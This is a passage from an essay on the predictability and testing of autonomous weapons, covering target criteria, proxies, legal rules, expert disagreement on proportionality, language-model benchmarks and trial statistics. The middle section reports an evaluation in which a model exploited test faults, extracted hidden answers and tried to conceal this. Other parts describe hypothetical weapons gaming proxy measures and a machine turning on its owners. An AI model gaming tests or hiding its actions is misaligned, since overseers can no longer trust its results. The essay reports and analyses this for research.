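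Bellaby's example of a decision that developers would like to automate is the signature strike, in which American forces attack unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern that officials link to militants. At present officials choose the pattern. A machine that extrapolated from past strikes could extend it to behaviour nobody had listed, and the commander might learn this only from its strikes. Bellaby's main concern is responsibility. He thinks the politicians and officers who use such a weapon would still have to answer for decisions they could neither control nor reasonably expect to predict.

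How serious this problem is depends on how often a weapon meets conditions that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Engineers call such a difference a distribution shift, and war produces many of them. Colijn and Podar mention changes in uniforms, and even in legal definitions, as a conflict goes on. Farmers may start carrying guns when looters arrive, and families may flee in trucks that armies also use. Such shifts are rarer in the open sea, and a commander on land can reduce them by confining the weapon to a small area for an hour. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons that travel far, or that armies use for years without retraining.

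### Mistakes under descriptive goals

Weapons with descriptive goals also make mistakes, some of them because they rely on proxies. A program trained to recognise tanks from photographs may have learned to recognise the desert behind them, in which case it will pass tests in the desert and fail in a forest. If proxies cause trouble for every trained system, we need a further reason to think that evaluative goals make behaviour especially hard to predict.

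Evaluative goals make behaviour hard to predict partly because testers may disagree about what counts as a mistake. With the tank recogniser, they can go to a forest, agree on which lorries it mistakes for tanks, and then correct the software or at least warn the commander. Testers of the drone in the valley would agree about most of the armed herders too. But if one herder phones the fighters whenever he sees a patrol, the analysts may disagree about whether he is a target, as lawyers do about the bomb-maker in her workshop, and so about whether attacking him is a mistake.

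The commander with the tank recogniser is unsure only whether the weapon will follow a known standard, while the commander with the drone is also unsure which standard it has. More tests can reduce both kinds of doubt where people agree on the answers, so the two cases differ only in degree. The difference is large for goals that depend on judging hostility or excessive harm, and small for a goal such as "armed adults in this uniform".

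### Agents defined by their objectives

Zárdai (2023) argues more broadly, in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, that autonomous agents, unlike ordinary machines, are defined by the objectives they pursue rather than by their behaviour. Because modern agents can learn and adjust their behaviour to reach an objective efficiently, even their designers often struggle to predict what they will do.

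This argument applies to more than evaluative goals. "Sink enemy submarines" is also an objective, and a clever submarine hunter might choose routes and ambushes no admiral would have thought of. Zárdai mainly describes uncertainty about means, and an evaluative goal adds uncertainty about who counts as a target. What Surrender Bot learns about wounding suggests that uncertainty about means can be a serious problem on its own.

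Zárdai concedes that industrial robots and chess programs cause no real problem because they pursue a handful of repetitive goals with limited means, so their behaviour patterns are fixed. But nobody can reliably predict a strong chess program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. People can still predict that it will beat a beginner. Defenders of autonomous weapons could similarly argue that even if a weapon protecting a convoy acts in surprising ways, we can predict that the convoy will arrive.

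But the rules of chess define winning completely, and sacrificing a knight hurts nobody, whereas the moves in the convoy's case are attacks on people. The prediction that the convoy will arrive may be sound even if the weapon destroys every other vehicle on the road. A commander who wants to know whom the weapon will kill has to predict its moves, or at least know which moves it will never make. Chess players know this much about a program, because it cannot move a bishop sideways however well it plays. Designers can give a weapon similar limits, for example by blocking any shot within 500 metres of certain coordinates, and these limits work because they are descriptive.

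Zárdai also warns against trusting a machine because it has behaved as a person would. If a different process produced the behaviour, the resemblance may not last, and quite small internal differences might cause big differences in behaviour. For example, the two drones in the valley both agreed with the analysts until they reached the village.

Zárdai makes an exception for machines that reason differently from us, provided their operators completely understand them, including whom they target and when they fire, and can explain this to a court or an expert committee. He expects such machines to be simple. A Harpy would be a reasonable candidate. The exception makes his position more moderate than his title, and it suggests that having an objective is less of a problem than having one whose working criterion nobody can read.

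Bellaby thinks a weapon with something like human moral judgement would be just as much of a problem. A machine with what he calls real autonomy could reflect on every value its makers gave it and reject any of them. It might count all lives equally and conclude that killing its owners would do less harm overall. It might weigh battlefield deaths against hunger and global warming, over a period it chose itself. He considers such a machine too unstable to use as a weapon and far beyond present technology. His argument depends heavily on how he defines autonomy, because a machine that is free to revise all its values is unpredictable almost by definition. People can question their values too, but most soldiers do not turn on their own side.

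### Pursuing the proxy

The drone in the valley only recognises people and fires at them. A system that also makes plans will look for ways to raise its score and may find some that its designers never considered. Engineers call this reward hacking. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon told to reduce the enemy's presence, which it measures by the sound of gunfire. It starts to attack building sites and celebratory fireworks because they are loud. Gunfire may be a fair measure of enemy presence until a weapon acts to make the noise stop.

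Their scenario is invented, and a competent designer would probably reject that measure. There is better evidence that capable AI systems exploit their scores, though it comes from software engineering. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. This figure, the 50% time horizon, is measured in hours of human work, not in how long the model can run.

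The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test setup, extracted hidden answers, and tried to conceal what it had done. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of setup. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, and The Decoder says METR considers neither figure reliable. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

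Passing the test was a proxy for doing the work, and the model found ways to pass without doing it. Anyone who took the score at face value would have badly misjudged what the model could do. This happened even though the goal was fairly descriptive, since people can usually check whether software works. A measurable goal therefore doesn't prevent this kind of surprise, but it does make it easier to detect, because a reviewer who sees a model copy a hidden answer knows that it hasn't solved the problem. If the goal were to reduce hostile activity in a province, reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as honest success.

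METR's result comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that could write and run code during the test and was not asked to judge targets, so the result does not give an error rate for any weapon. Neither a Phalanx gun nor a drone that only compares pictures with a fixed criterion can search for hidden answers. The result matters for weapons to the extent that armies give them similar freedom to plan, which some planners want to do. An American military roadmap that Bellaby quotes describes autonomy as the ability to "independently develop and select among different courses of action to achieve goals".

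### Learning, other machines and enemies

A weapon that keeps learning after launch can come to behave differently from the version engineers tested. Blanchard and colleagues note that learning may improve performance and help a weapon adjust to changing conditions, but also increases overall unpredictability. Under a descriptive goal, learning mostly changes how well the weapon finds its targets, while under an evaluative goal it may also change what the weapon treats as a target. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that learns to attack whatever seems crucial to the enemy's supplies and gradually moves on to civilian bridges and power plants.

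A weapon that keeps learning after launch also gets poor feedback. When it kills a herder by mistake, it may never receive a correction. If its software records the strike as a success because nobody shot back, it learns to repeat the mistake. Armies can remove this source of unpredictability by switching off learning before launch, but the weapon then cannot adapt when the battlefield changes.

Other machines can create conditions that no test contained. Suppose one drone strikes a house and the neighbours run out carrying whatever they can. A second drone, from a different manufacturer, identifies hostile people partly by whether they are "running in a group with long objects", so it may classify the neighbours as hostile. This could happen even if each drone had passed its own tests, because nobody tested the second one in a street that the first had just bombed.

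Enemies create new conditions on purpose. Once fighters notice that a drone does not attack people without visible weapons, they will wrap their rifles in blankets. If the army then retrains the drone to attack people carrying long bundles, it may attack people carrying firewood. Enemies can also fool a descriptive weapon, by switching off a radar or building a decoy. But the owners of a Harpy know that it targets radar signals, so they can guess what the enemy will try. Owners who do not know their drone's criterion may discover its weakness only when the enemy exploits it.

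### Whether a known error rate is enough

Armies already use weapons whose individual effects they cannot predict. A gunner does not know exactly where the next shell will land, but he knows how widely his shells scatter, and commanders use that knowledge to plan. Perhaps a commander likewise needs only a low, well-measured overall error rate from an autonomous weapon.

An error rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. If the drone that fires at armed adults recognises rifles perfectly, its share of wrongful attacks equals the share of armed people in the area who are not lawful targets. In a district where 1% of armed people are herders, 1% of its attacks are wrongful. In the next district, where half of them are herders, the same drone is wrong half the time. A commander could not foresee this from the 1% rate alone, but could by knowing the drone's criterion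 and asking who carries guns in the second district.

The errors also have a different pattern. Shells that miss scatter around a point that somebody chose, but a drone with a faulty proxy makes the same mistake whenever it meets the same kind of person. A low overall error rate can therefore hide the fact that it attacks every herder it sees. Blanchard and colleagues point out that one malfunction can cause several unintended attacks. A faulty proxy can also cause them when nothing has malfunctioned.

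With an evaluative goal, people may also disagree about the error rate. If two teams of lawyers review the same 100 attacks and disagree about ten of them, one team may report an error rate of 2% and the other 12%. A known error rate could still be enough for some purposes, if the conditions of use match those of the tests and people agree on what counts as an error. Both requirements are easier to meet when the targets are radars than when they are hostile people in a valley.

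### Weapons that the enemy cannot predict

Armies want weapons that the enemy cannot predict, because a drone that always flies the same route is easy to shoot down. Requiring weapons to be predictable might seem to give up this advantage.

Making a drone predictable to its owner would mostly not make it predictable to the enemy, because the two need to predict different things. The owner can fix which kinds of objects the drone may attack and leave its route, timing and speed to chance. The owner then still knows that it will attack only radars with certain signatures, but the enemy doesn't know when or from where it will come. The owner can also keep the list of signatures secret.

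Where the drone flies affects what it finds, so a random route makes each attack less predictable for the owner as well. He can tolerate this if he has considered everything the drone might find along the possible routes and would accept an attack on any of it. With an evaluative goal he cannot make that check, because he would first have to know which people along those routes the drone would treat as hostile.

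## Whether target judgement can be written as rules or learned from examples

To verify a weapon before use, testers need a specification or an answer key to compare its behaviour with. A specification sets out what the weapon must do in each kind of situation, and an answer key lists example situations with the right response to each. The Harpy's library of radar signatures can serve as either. For a weapon that attacks threats to a convoy, somebody first has to produce the specification or the key, and critics doubt that anyone can.

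### Whether anyone can codify moral judgement

Codifying moral judgement means writing a finite set of rules that would lead even someone with no moral sense to the right answer in every case. Some philosophical critics of autonomous weapons argue that this is impossible, and that a computer can only follow codified rules. If both claims are true, no computer can judge targets as a good soldier would.

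Even philosophers who like rules support the first premise. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1863 that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy go further and think that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. For example, a man's walking towards a checkpoint is a reason to fire if he is hiding a bomb, but a reason to hold fire if he is trying to surrender.

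Rules also need someone to apply them. Brad Hooker, who defends a moral theory built on rules, accepts that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation. Suppose a programmer writes "spare anyone who is surrendering" and adds that surrendering means raising both hands above the shoulders. A man with a broken arm cannot do that, so she adds an exception for injured people, and now the weapon needs a rule for recognising injuries. She could keep adding rules for years and still miss cases that arise in the next battle.

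This argument is convincing for orders such as "attack threats", but not for every order. Engineers can codify which radars a Harpy may attack without codifying the rest of morality. The argument also doesn't show how often a good set of rules would go wrong. Rules that failed once in a million cases would not fully codify moral judgement, but testers might still be very happy with them.

The second premise is weaker. A trained system follows rules in the sense that it performs fixed arithmetic on numbers from its sensors, but nobody wrote that arithmetic as moral rules. The premise is therefore false of trained systems if "rules" means rules that people write and can read. If the word covers any arithmetic, the first premise becomes doubtful, because nobody has proved that arithmetic could never match the verdicts of good judges, and a trained network might codify moral judgement in a form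 nobody can read.

The argument therefore doesn't show that a machine can't judge targets well. But if its first premise is right and nobody can write down what good judgement requires, testers have no complete specification against which to verify a weapon with a broad evaluative goal, however well it performs.

### Why legal rules are hard to program

The law looks more promising, because states have already written it down. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point argues that following the law is still much harder than people assume. He describes three difficulties, which he calls heterogeneity, semantic variation and global reasoning.

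Heterogeneity means that laws differ in kind. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape to the right" is completely specific. A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them. Laws fall all along the range between these, and some forbid actions while others permit them. A programmer can handle the more specific laws by writing more code (Schieman notes that an operating system may have about 100 million lines), so heterogeneity doesn't rule out a machine that follows them.

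Semantic variation is variation in what a rule's words mean. For operations at sea or in the air, Additional Protocol I requires each side to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule could restrict commanders a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how demanding a standard "reasonable" is. Schieman cites research in which ordinary people's use of the word followed social norms, and he infers that its meaning may differ between communities.

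Global reasoning is difficult because lawyers rarely apply one rule alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", and someone who knew only those words might not guess that lawyers generally read them as a ban on assassination. Rules can also conflict. The first Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, according to Schieman, commanders have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving life-saving care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. Deciding whether that permission is right requires weighing the convention's purpose against the military problem.

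He says this makes for a very ambitious research programme, though he doesn't claim that any of it is impossible for a machine. The difficulty over meaning seems the worst of the three for verification. With enough legal help, engineers might list how the rules interact, but they can't program "reasonable" until somebody decides how much precaution it requires. A ministry could decide that it means watching a building for ten minutes and counting the people who go in. Testers could check whether a weapon did this, and critics could object that ten minutes is too short. But the ten minutes would be a proxy, like the speed rule for the convoy, and a weapon that followed it could still attack when a reasonable person would have waited.

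### What the computability argument proves

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, offer a mathematical proof that a robot cannot always recognise the right choice, even when it has all the facts. In their example, an engineer with a villainous past delivers software to control a railway switch and hands over the complete code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if any input would ever make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working. Otherwise it must let her go. The code therefore determines which choice is right.

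The proof depends on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop when it runs on a given input. No program can answer this correctly in every case:

1. Suppose there were a program, H, that always gave the right answer.
2. Then someone could write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If H answers yes, D runs for ever. If H answers no, D stops.
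3. Now give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so there can be no such program.

Englert and colleagues then turn this into a problem about the railway switch. For any program P, the engineer can write switch software that, when it receives a signal *n* digits long, runs P for *n* steps and diverts the trolley if P has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but a signal that makes it divert the trolley exists if and only if P eventually stops. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

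The proof is sound, but it assumes that the robot must judge any program anyone could write, without ever making a mistake or failing to answer. In the military version of the example, which keeps these assumptions, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles, and drones must land on suspicious cars and lorries, inspect their programs, and use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious. A weapon that has to judge a truck from its speed and load doesn't face this task. A commander might also be content with a weapon that holds fire whenever it can't reach an answer, although the proof counts that as a failure. The paper concedes that the impossible cases may be rare and contrived, because the theorem is about the worst case.

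Like the older proofs about predicting programs, this one applies to any goal. The robot guard has no difficult value judgement to make, and a robot with a purely descriptive goal, such as "report every program that can divert a trolley", would face the same problem.

The paper's practical advice is more relevant. It recommends that makers of such machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The theorem allows such proofs for particular programs. Engineers might prove that a Harpy's software never orders an attack unless the radar signal matches the library and the weapon is inside its permitted area. To do the same for the convoy weapon, they would first need a mathematical definition of a threat.

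Englert and colleagues also foresee that a government might misuse their result to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error. That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem does not justify deploying a weapon that fires when its target judgement is uncertain.

### Using examples in place of rules

Developers can train a system to judge situations from examples, roughly as children learn to recognise cruelty long before they can define it. They collect situations, ask people for a verdict on each, and adjust the system until it gives the same verdicts. Stanford University's *Benchmarking agents* describes one such system, Delphi, a model of common-sense moral reasoning. Its developers trained it "in a bottom-up manner" on Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgements, without first writing a moral theory for it to apply.

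Schieman considers this reply as an objection to his own argument. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued for weapons that obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Perhaps, then, it is enough if a weapon's behaviour conforms to the law, whether or not the weapon represents the law internally. Schieman has some sympathy with this, but he points out that behaviour can conform to a rule by accident. As he types, he conforms to an imaginary rule that he must wear shoes while using the computer, but that rule does not influence what he does.

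A machine trained only on lawful attacks might likewise learn not to target civilians *other things being equal*, whereas the law forbids targeting them at all. Schieman thinks nobody could be confident which rule the machine had learned, because nobody can read the rule in the trained system. The drone that attacked the armed herders had conformed to the law by accident in this way until it reached their village. Whether a machine must also act for the right reasons is a separate moral question.

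So the reply refutes the claim that a machine needs written moral rules, but people still have to label the examples. If analysts label a scene "hostile" when a man films a patrol with his phone, the weapon will learn to treat such men as hostile. If testers then use the same analysts' labels as the answer key, the weapon will pass. The standard that nobody managed to write as a rule is now implicit in thousands of labels, and the test can be no more reliable than those labels.

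### How language models do on legal scenarios

Schieman quotes a colleague who said in 2022 that machines "aren't even stupid", meaning that they did not yet understand anything, even badly. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have improved much since then, and researchers have begun to test them on questions of law and war.

*WARBENCH* (2026) gave models 136 military scenarios and scored how well they complied with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5%. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-source model, scored 79.0%. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model of the kind developers optimise for portable devices, scored 31.0%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19%, and restricted weapons 11%. The small models made fundamental errors, while the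 best ones occasionally misjudged proportionality when several tactical aims competed.

Models scored lower in a pilot test on human rights law, which overlaps with the law of war but is a different subject. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had human rights lawyers and other professionals annotate realistic scenarios, and scored several kinds of legal reasoning separately. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, where 1 is perfect, and their scores on particular tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. The two tests differ in subject and method, so their scores can't be compared directly, but it would be rash to infer that a model that scores well on one kind of legal question reasons well about others.

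These results count against the older claim that computers can't handle words such as "proportionate" because nobody can define them. The better models handle such words well enough to make lawful choices in most of the *WARBENCH* scenarios, and newer models may do better. The models may not really understand the words, as a sceptic could object, but a tester cares mainly about whether they will keep giving good answers.

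However, these tests differ greatly from using a model in a weapon. A written scenario supplies many of the facts. If the text mentions a civilian bus, the model doesn't have to work out from a blurred video whether the thing on the road is a bus, or who is in it. A weapon that has to work without a radio link must also carry its software on board, and the small models that are easiest to carry had the worst scores.

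Whether a model has committed the most common violation in *WARBENCH*, disproportionate harm to civilians, also depends heavily on who is judging. Lawyers will agree that a model broke the law if it bombed a hospital that was full of patients and had no military use, but they may disagree about whether eight civilian deaths are disproportionate to destroying an ammunition store.

### Robbins's argument about efficacy

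In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins takes this worry much further, arguing that machines with evaluative outputs "cannot be evaluated for efficacy". Testers can measure how well a program detects rifles by checking how often a rifle was present when it reported one, but they have no similar fact to check when a program reports that a man is suspicious.

According to Robbins, people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it. If a sentry calls a man suspicious, the sergeant asks why. "He has walked past the fuel depot four times" is a better answer than "I don't like his coat". Robbins thinks contemporary AI can't provide such considerations, so people can't assess its evaluations.

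He also warns that machines that evaluate could change our values. This could affect the answer key. Suppose analysts learn their job by reading a program's labels, and the army later asks those analysts to write the key for the program's next test. The program will score well because the analysts have learned to label things the way it does.

Robbins's claim is too strong. Nearly everyone would condemn bombing the orphanage in Schuller's example, so a program that classified it as acceptable would fail the test however it reached that output. Testers can also measure how often a program's outputs match the judgements of a group of competent judges, which is some evidence of how effective it is. But his argument does show that a score of 95% means the program matched the answers of the people who wrote the key 95% of the time. A buyer who reads the score as a measure of how often the program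 is right will be misled, unless other competent people would have written almost the same key.

### How far experts agree about proportionality

Researchers can test whether competent people would write the same key. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) did so for the rule of proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

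*Unreliable Protection* examined whether experts' answers converged, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias. Unlike the laypeople, academics and officers responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group's answers converged to a reasonable degree. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers, and the level of agreement also differed considerably between Americans and non-Americans.

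The experts mostly agreed about what matters but not about how much it matters. One can write the rule as an inequality in which an attack is lawful if the expected harm is no more than *k* times the expected military advantage. The experts understood that a greater advantage can justify more harm, but they did not agree on *k*. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped that experts would help them find this number, but "they couldn't".

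An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), found something similar when 331 lawyers and legal academics judged cases of targeted killing, in which a state kills a suspected terrorist it has singled out. Their judgements followed the relevant facts, but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. The correlation doesn't prove that ideology caused the judgements, but an army that recruits its labellers from one political camp should still expect their labels to reflect that camp's preferences.

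Some of the disagreement is about what to count as military advantage. Geiss reports in *The Principle of Proportionality* that there is "considerable controversy" over how far commanders may count the safety of their own troops. For the convoy, this could decide whether an attack is permitted, because the main reason to destroy a truck that may carry a bomb is to keep the soldiers alive. A lawyer who gives the soldiers' safety little weight will permit far fewer attacks than one who gives it full weight, even if the two lawyers agree on every fact about the truck.

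These experiments don't show what share of real attacks experts would disagree about. The researchers used only two scenarios, and people who set different limits on civilian deaths can still agree about many attacks. If one officer would accept up to five civilian deaths for a certain target and another up to fifteen, they would disagree only about attacks they expected to kill six to fifteen civilians.

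The difference between experts and laypeople also matters for learning from examples. Asking thousands of ordinary people is a cheap way to collect labels, and it might work for everyday morality. For proportionality, the 2020 study suggests that laypeople's labels would be disputed and would also depend less on the relevant facts than experts' labels do.

### A score that depends on the panel

Suppose two panels of experts, A and B, each give yes-or-no verdicts on the same 100 possible attacks, and they disagree about 20 of them. A targeting system that matches panel A on 95 of the attacks will match panel B on between 75 and 85.

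The system's score against panel B depends on which five cases panel A marked wrong. If the panels agree on all five, panel B also marks them wrong, along with the 20 disputed cases, on which the system sides with panel A. The score is then 75%. If all five are disputed cases, the system matches panel B on those five and on all 80 agreed cases, and its score is 85%.

| | All five on agreed cases | All five on disputed cases |
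|---|---|---|
| Agreed cases the system gets right, out of 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Disputed cases where it sides with A | 20 | 15 |
| Disputed cases where it sides with B | 0 | 5 |
| Score from panel A | 95% | 95% |
| Score from panel B | 75% | 85% |

If the panels disagree on a share *d* of cases and the system departs from panel A on a smaller share *e*, its error rate against panel B will be between *d* − *e* and *d* + *e*, provided the panels agree on at least a share *e* of cases. With *d* = 20% and *e* = 5%, the system's error rate is 5% against panel A and 15% to 25% against panel B.

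A government that requires 90% agreement would buy this system if panel A marked the test and reject it if panel B did. Better engineering can't solve this, because any answer to a disputed case agrees with one panel and disagrees with the other. Even the best possible system would average only 90% agreement across the two panels.

In the table, Panel A gives both versions of the system 95%, but one made five mistakes that all the experts recognise as mistakes, while the other made none of that kind. I would be much less worried by the second, but a test team can tell them apart only if it asks more than one panel.

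### Testing only the clear cases

One way around the disagreement is to test a weapon only on cases where experts agree. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models in simulated conflicts, separates clear cases from unclear ones. It counts how often a model chooses a purely civilian target and treats any such choice as apparently crossing a legal red line. It also counts choices of dual-use infrastructure, such as a bridge that both soldiers and civilians need, but doesn't treat them as illegal in themselves. They fall in a grey zone where someone would have to assess proportionality and precautions carefully.

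Testing on clear cases is a good way to reject bad weapons. A system that attacks purely civilian targets in a test has failed by almost anyone's standard, so testers can be fairly confident in failing it. But a pass is little evidence of how a weapon will handle disputed cases. In the two-panel example, a test on the 80 agreed cases would not show how the weapon handles the 20 disputed ones, and the weapon would still have to respond to cases like those in the field.

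The army could instead tell the weapon to attack only in clear cases, such as those where nine out of ten experts on a given panel would approve, and hold fire in all the others. Whether the experts would approve an attack is a descriptive question, because researchers can ask them, even though whether the attack is right may be an evaluative one. Testers could then check how well the weapon predicts the panel's answers.

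Expert approval would still be a proxy. The panel could be wrong, or its members could agree only because the army chose people who think alike. The weapon would also have to recognise from its sensors that a case was clear. A truck full of explosives is a clear case for people who know what it contains, but the weapon's sensors may show only a truck. Even so, people could read this goal, argue about who should be on the panel, and test the weapon against it, which is more than they can do with the order to attack threats.

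### Accepting a range of answers

Lawyers judge proportionality by the standard of a "reasonable military commander", which Henderson examines in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*. The law allows two reasonable commanders to reach different decisions, so one might mark a weapon's answer as correct if any reasonable commander could have given it.

If either panel's approval is enough, the system in the example scores between 95% and 100%, because it can't be wrong on a disputed case. This gives a machine the same latitude as a person, which seems fair, but the effect is different when an army makes thousands of copies of the machine.

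Suppose that in each of the 20 disputed cases one panel would attack and the other would not. If commanders are equally likely to agree with either panel, they will attack in about ten of these cases. A weapon that attacks whenever any reasonable commander might do so will attack in all 20. Each attack is within the acceptable range, but the weapon has doubled the number of disputed attacks. Disagreement among commanders limits how often an army applies the more permissive standard, and that limit disappears if every copy of the weapon applies it.

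An army could avoid this by requiring approval from both panels. The weapon would then make none of the disputed attacks, but it would also pass up some targets that many lawyers would have let it hit. Alternatively, the army could require the weapon to attack in no more disputed cases than commanders would. Either way, testers need to see the overall pattern of decisions, which they would miss if they only marked each answer as reasonable or unreasonable. They must also decide who counts as reasonable, a word that Schieman found hard to define.

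### Marking the reasons

Law examiners often give marks for the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so a student can earn a good mark despite reaching a conclusion the examiner rejects. Testers could grade machines the same way. Thais and colleagues do something like this by adapting a method law students learn for analysing legal problems. A model has to identify the issue, find the relevant rule, apply it to the facts and propose a remedy, so the testers can see which stage it gets wrong.

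Proportionality also has stages. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the rule applies only if the harm is incidental to an attack on a military objective. If the rule applies, the harm is then weighed against the advantage. Experts may agree that a model misidentified the objective, or left out the people in the next building, even if they disagree about the final weighing. Some disagreements are about whether the rule applies at all. The *Joint Symposium* notes that there is no common understanding of what counts as an "attack".

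Language models can write out considerations for their verdicts, which weakens Robbins's claim that contemporary AI can't provide any. But a model, like a person, can write a good justification that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Robbins also argues, in his dissertation on counter-terrorism, that AI seems to be irrelevant if people already know the conditions that justify a decision. This is right for some targets, and a short list of conditions in an ordinary program would be safer for them. The argument is less convincing where people can recognise good reasons when they see them but couldn't have listed them all beforehand.

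Testers can partly avoid the problem of insincere reasons by changing the facts and checking whether the verdict changes. If a system approves an attack that would kill twenty civilians but rejects the same attack when it would kill two, it is wrong on any expert's view, so testers don't need an answer key to spot the error. The 2020 experiment similarly checked whether people's answers responded to relevant facts. Testers can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the country. This is worth trying because several models in *WARBENCH* refused some scenarios (GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4%), but none refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence there was just as severe.

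These checks can expose a system that reasons badly, but they can't determine how much civilian harm a military advantage justifies. A system that accepts one civilian death for a given advantage and another that accepts ten could both pass, because both may become stricter as the expected harm rises and more lenient as the advantage grows. Someone has to choose between them by setting *k*, and the experts in the 2020 study did not agree on its value.

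## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

Suppose an army settles all these disagreements. Its lawyers agree on a value for *k* and on what counts as hostile, and they write an answer key that no competent person disputes. The test team still has to find out before a war, on a test range or a computer, whether the weapon will give those answers during one.

### Five ways to test target judgement

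The cheapest method is to run the weapon's software on recorded scenes and compare its choices with the answer key. A computer can process thousands of scenes overnight. The result shows how often the software agrees with the key on scenes like the recorded ones, and testers can break it down to see, for example, whether the software does worse at dusk. But a recording fixes the camera's position, so it can't test what happens if a real drone flies lower for a better view of a man it can't classify confidently, or passes him too fast for its camera to capture his hands.

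In a simulation, the scene changes as the drone moves. Programmers can also add situations nobody has filmed, such as a funeral procession in fog. The results apply to the real world only as far as the simulation resembles it, and simulations are least realistic in the cases where target judgement is hardest. Engineers have good equations for how infrared light passes through fog, but nobody has equally good ones for how a frightened driver behaves at a checkpoint. A programmer has to guess how the driver would behave, so the test shows how the weapon handles the behaviour the programmer chose.

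Live trials use the real weapon with its real sensors, so they catch faults the other methods miss, such as a camera that blurs when the engine gets hot. They are slow and expensive, and they suit some targets better than others. An army can park real tanks on a test range, but it has to use actors to play hostile people. An actor carrying a dummy bomb towards a checkpoint does not expect to die, so he may not walk like a bomber who does.

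A formal proof shows that software has some property for every possible input, including inputs nobody thought of. But a proof that a Harpy never attacks outside its permitted area would assume that the weapon's estimate of its position is correct, and an enemy can make that assumption false by faking satellite navigation signals. Engineers can sometimes prove that tiny changes to the brightness of each pixel in an image will not change the label a trained classifier gives it. Such a proof helps against some kinds of tampering, but it is no evidence that the original label was right, because a classifier that labelled everybody hostile would also satisfy it.

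Finally, testers can act as the enemy. They hide rifles, build decoys, paint odd patterns on vehicles, and use computers to search for small changes to an image that reverse the weapon's decision. Whenever they fool the weapon, engineers learn about a definite fault they can try to fix. If they find nothing, the weapon may be robust, or the testers may not have been clever enough or may have run out of time. This method also gives no error rate, because testers choose scenes likely to fool the weapon, however rarely such scenes occur.

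The methods work well together for testing the order to destroy radars of a certain type. A laboratory can play tens of thousands of recorded signals to the receiver, engineers can prove properties of the matching step, and a few live flights can check the rest. The order to destroy threats to the convoy is harder to test because each trial needs a whole situation, including a driver with some intention. Testers will have fewer trials, and the trials will be less realistic, even if everyone agrees on the correct judgement in each one.

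### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* trials. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. Statisticians put a limit on this luck as follows:

1. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
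3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If the weapon makes no mistakes in 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. At ten minutes per trial, this would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of testing day and night. If the weapon makes a single mistake, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

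Even a low error rate can produce frequent mistakes if the weapons make many decisions. If an army has 100 drones and each assesses 100 people a day, they make 10,000 decisions a day. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, they would wrongly attack or wrongly spare one person a day on average.

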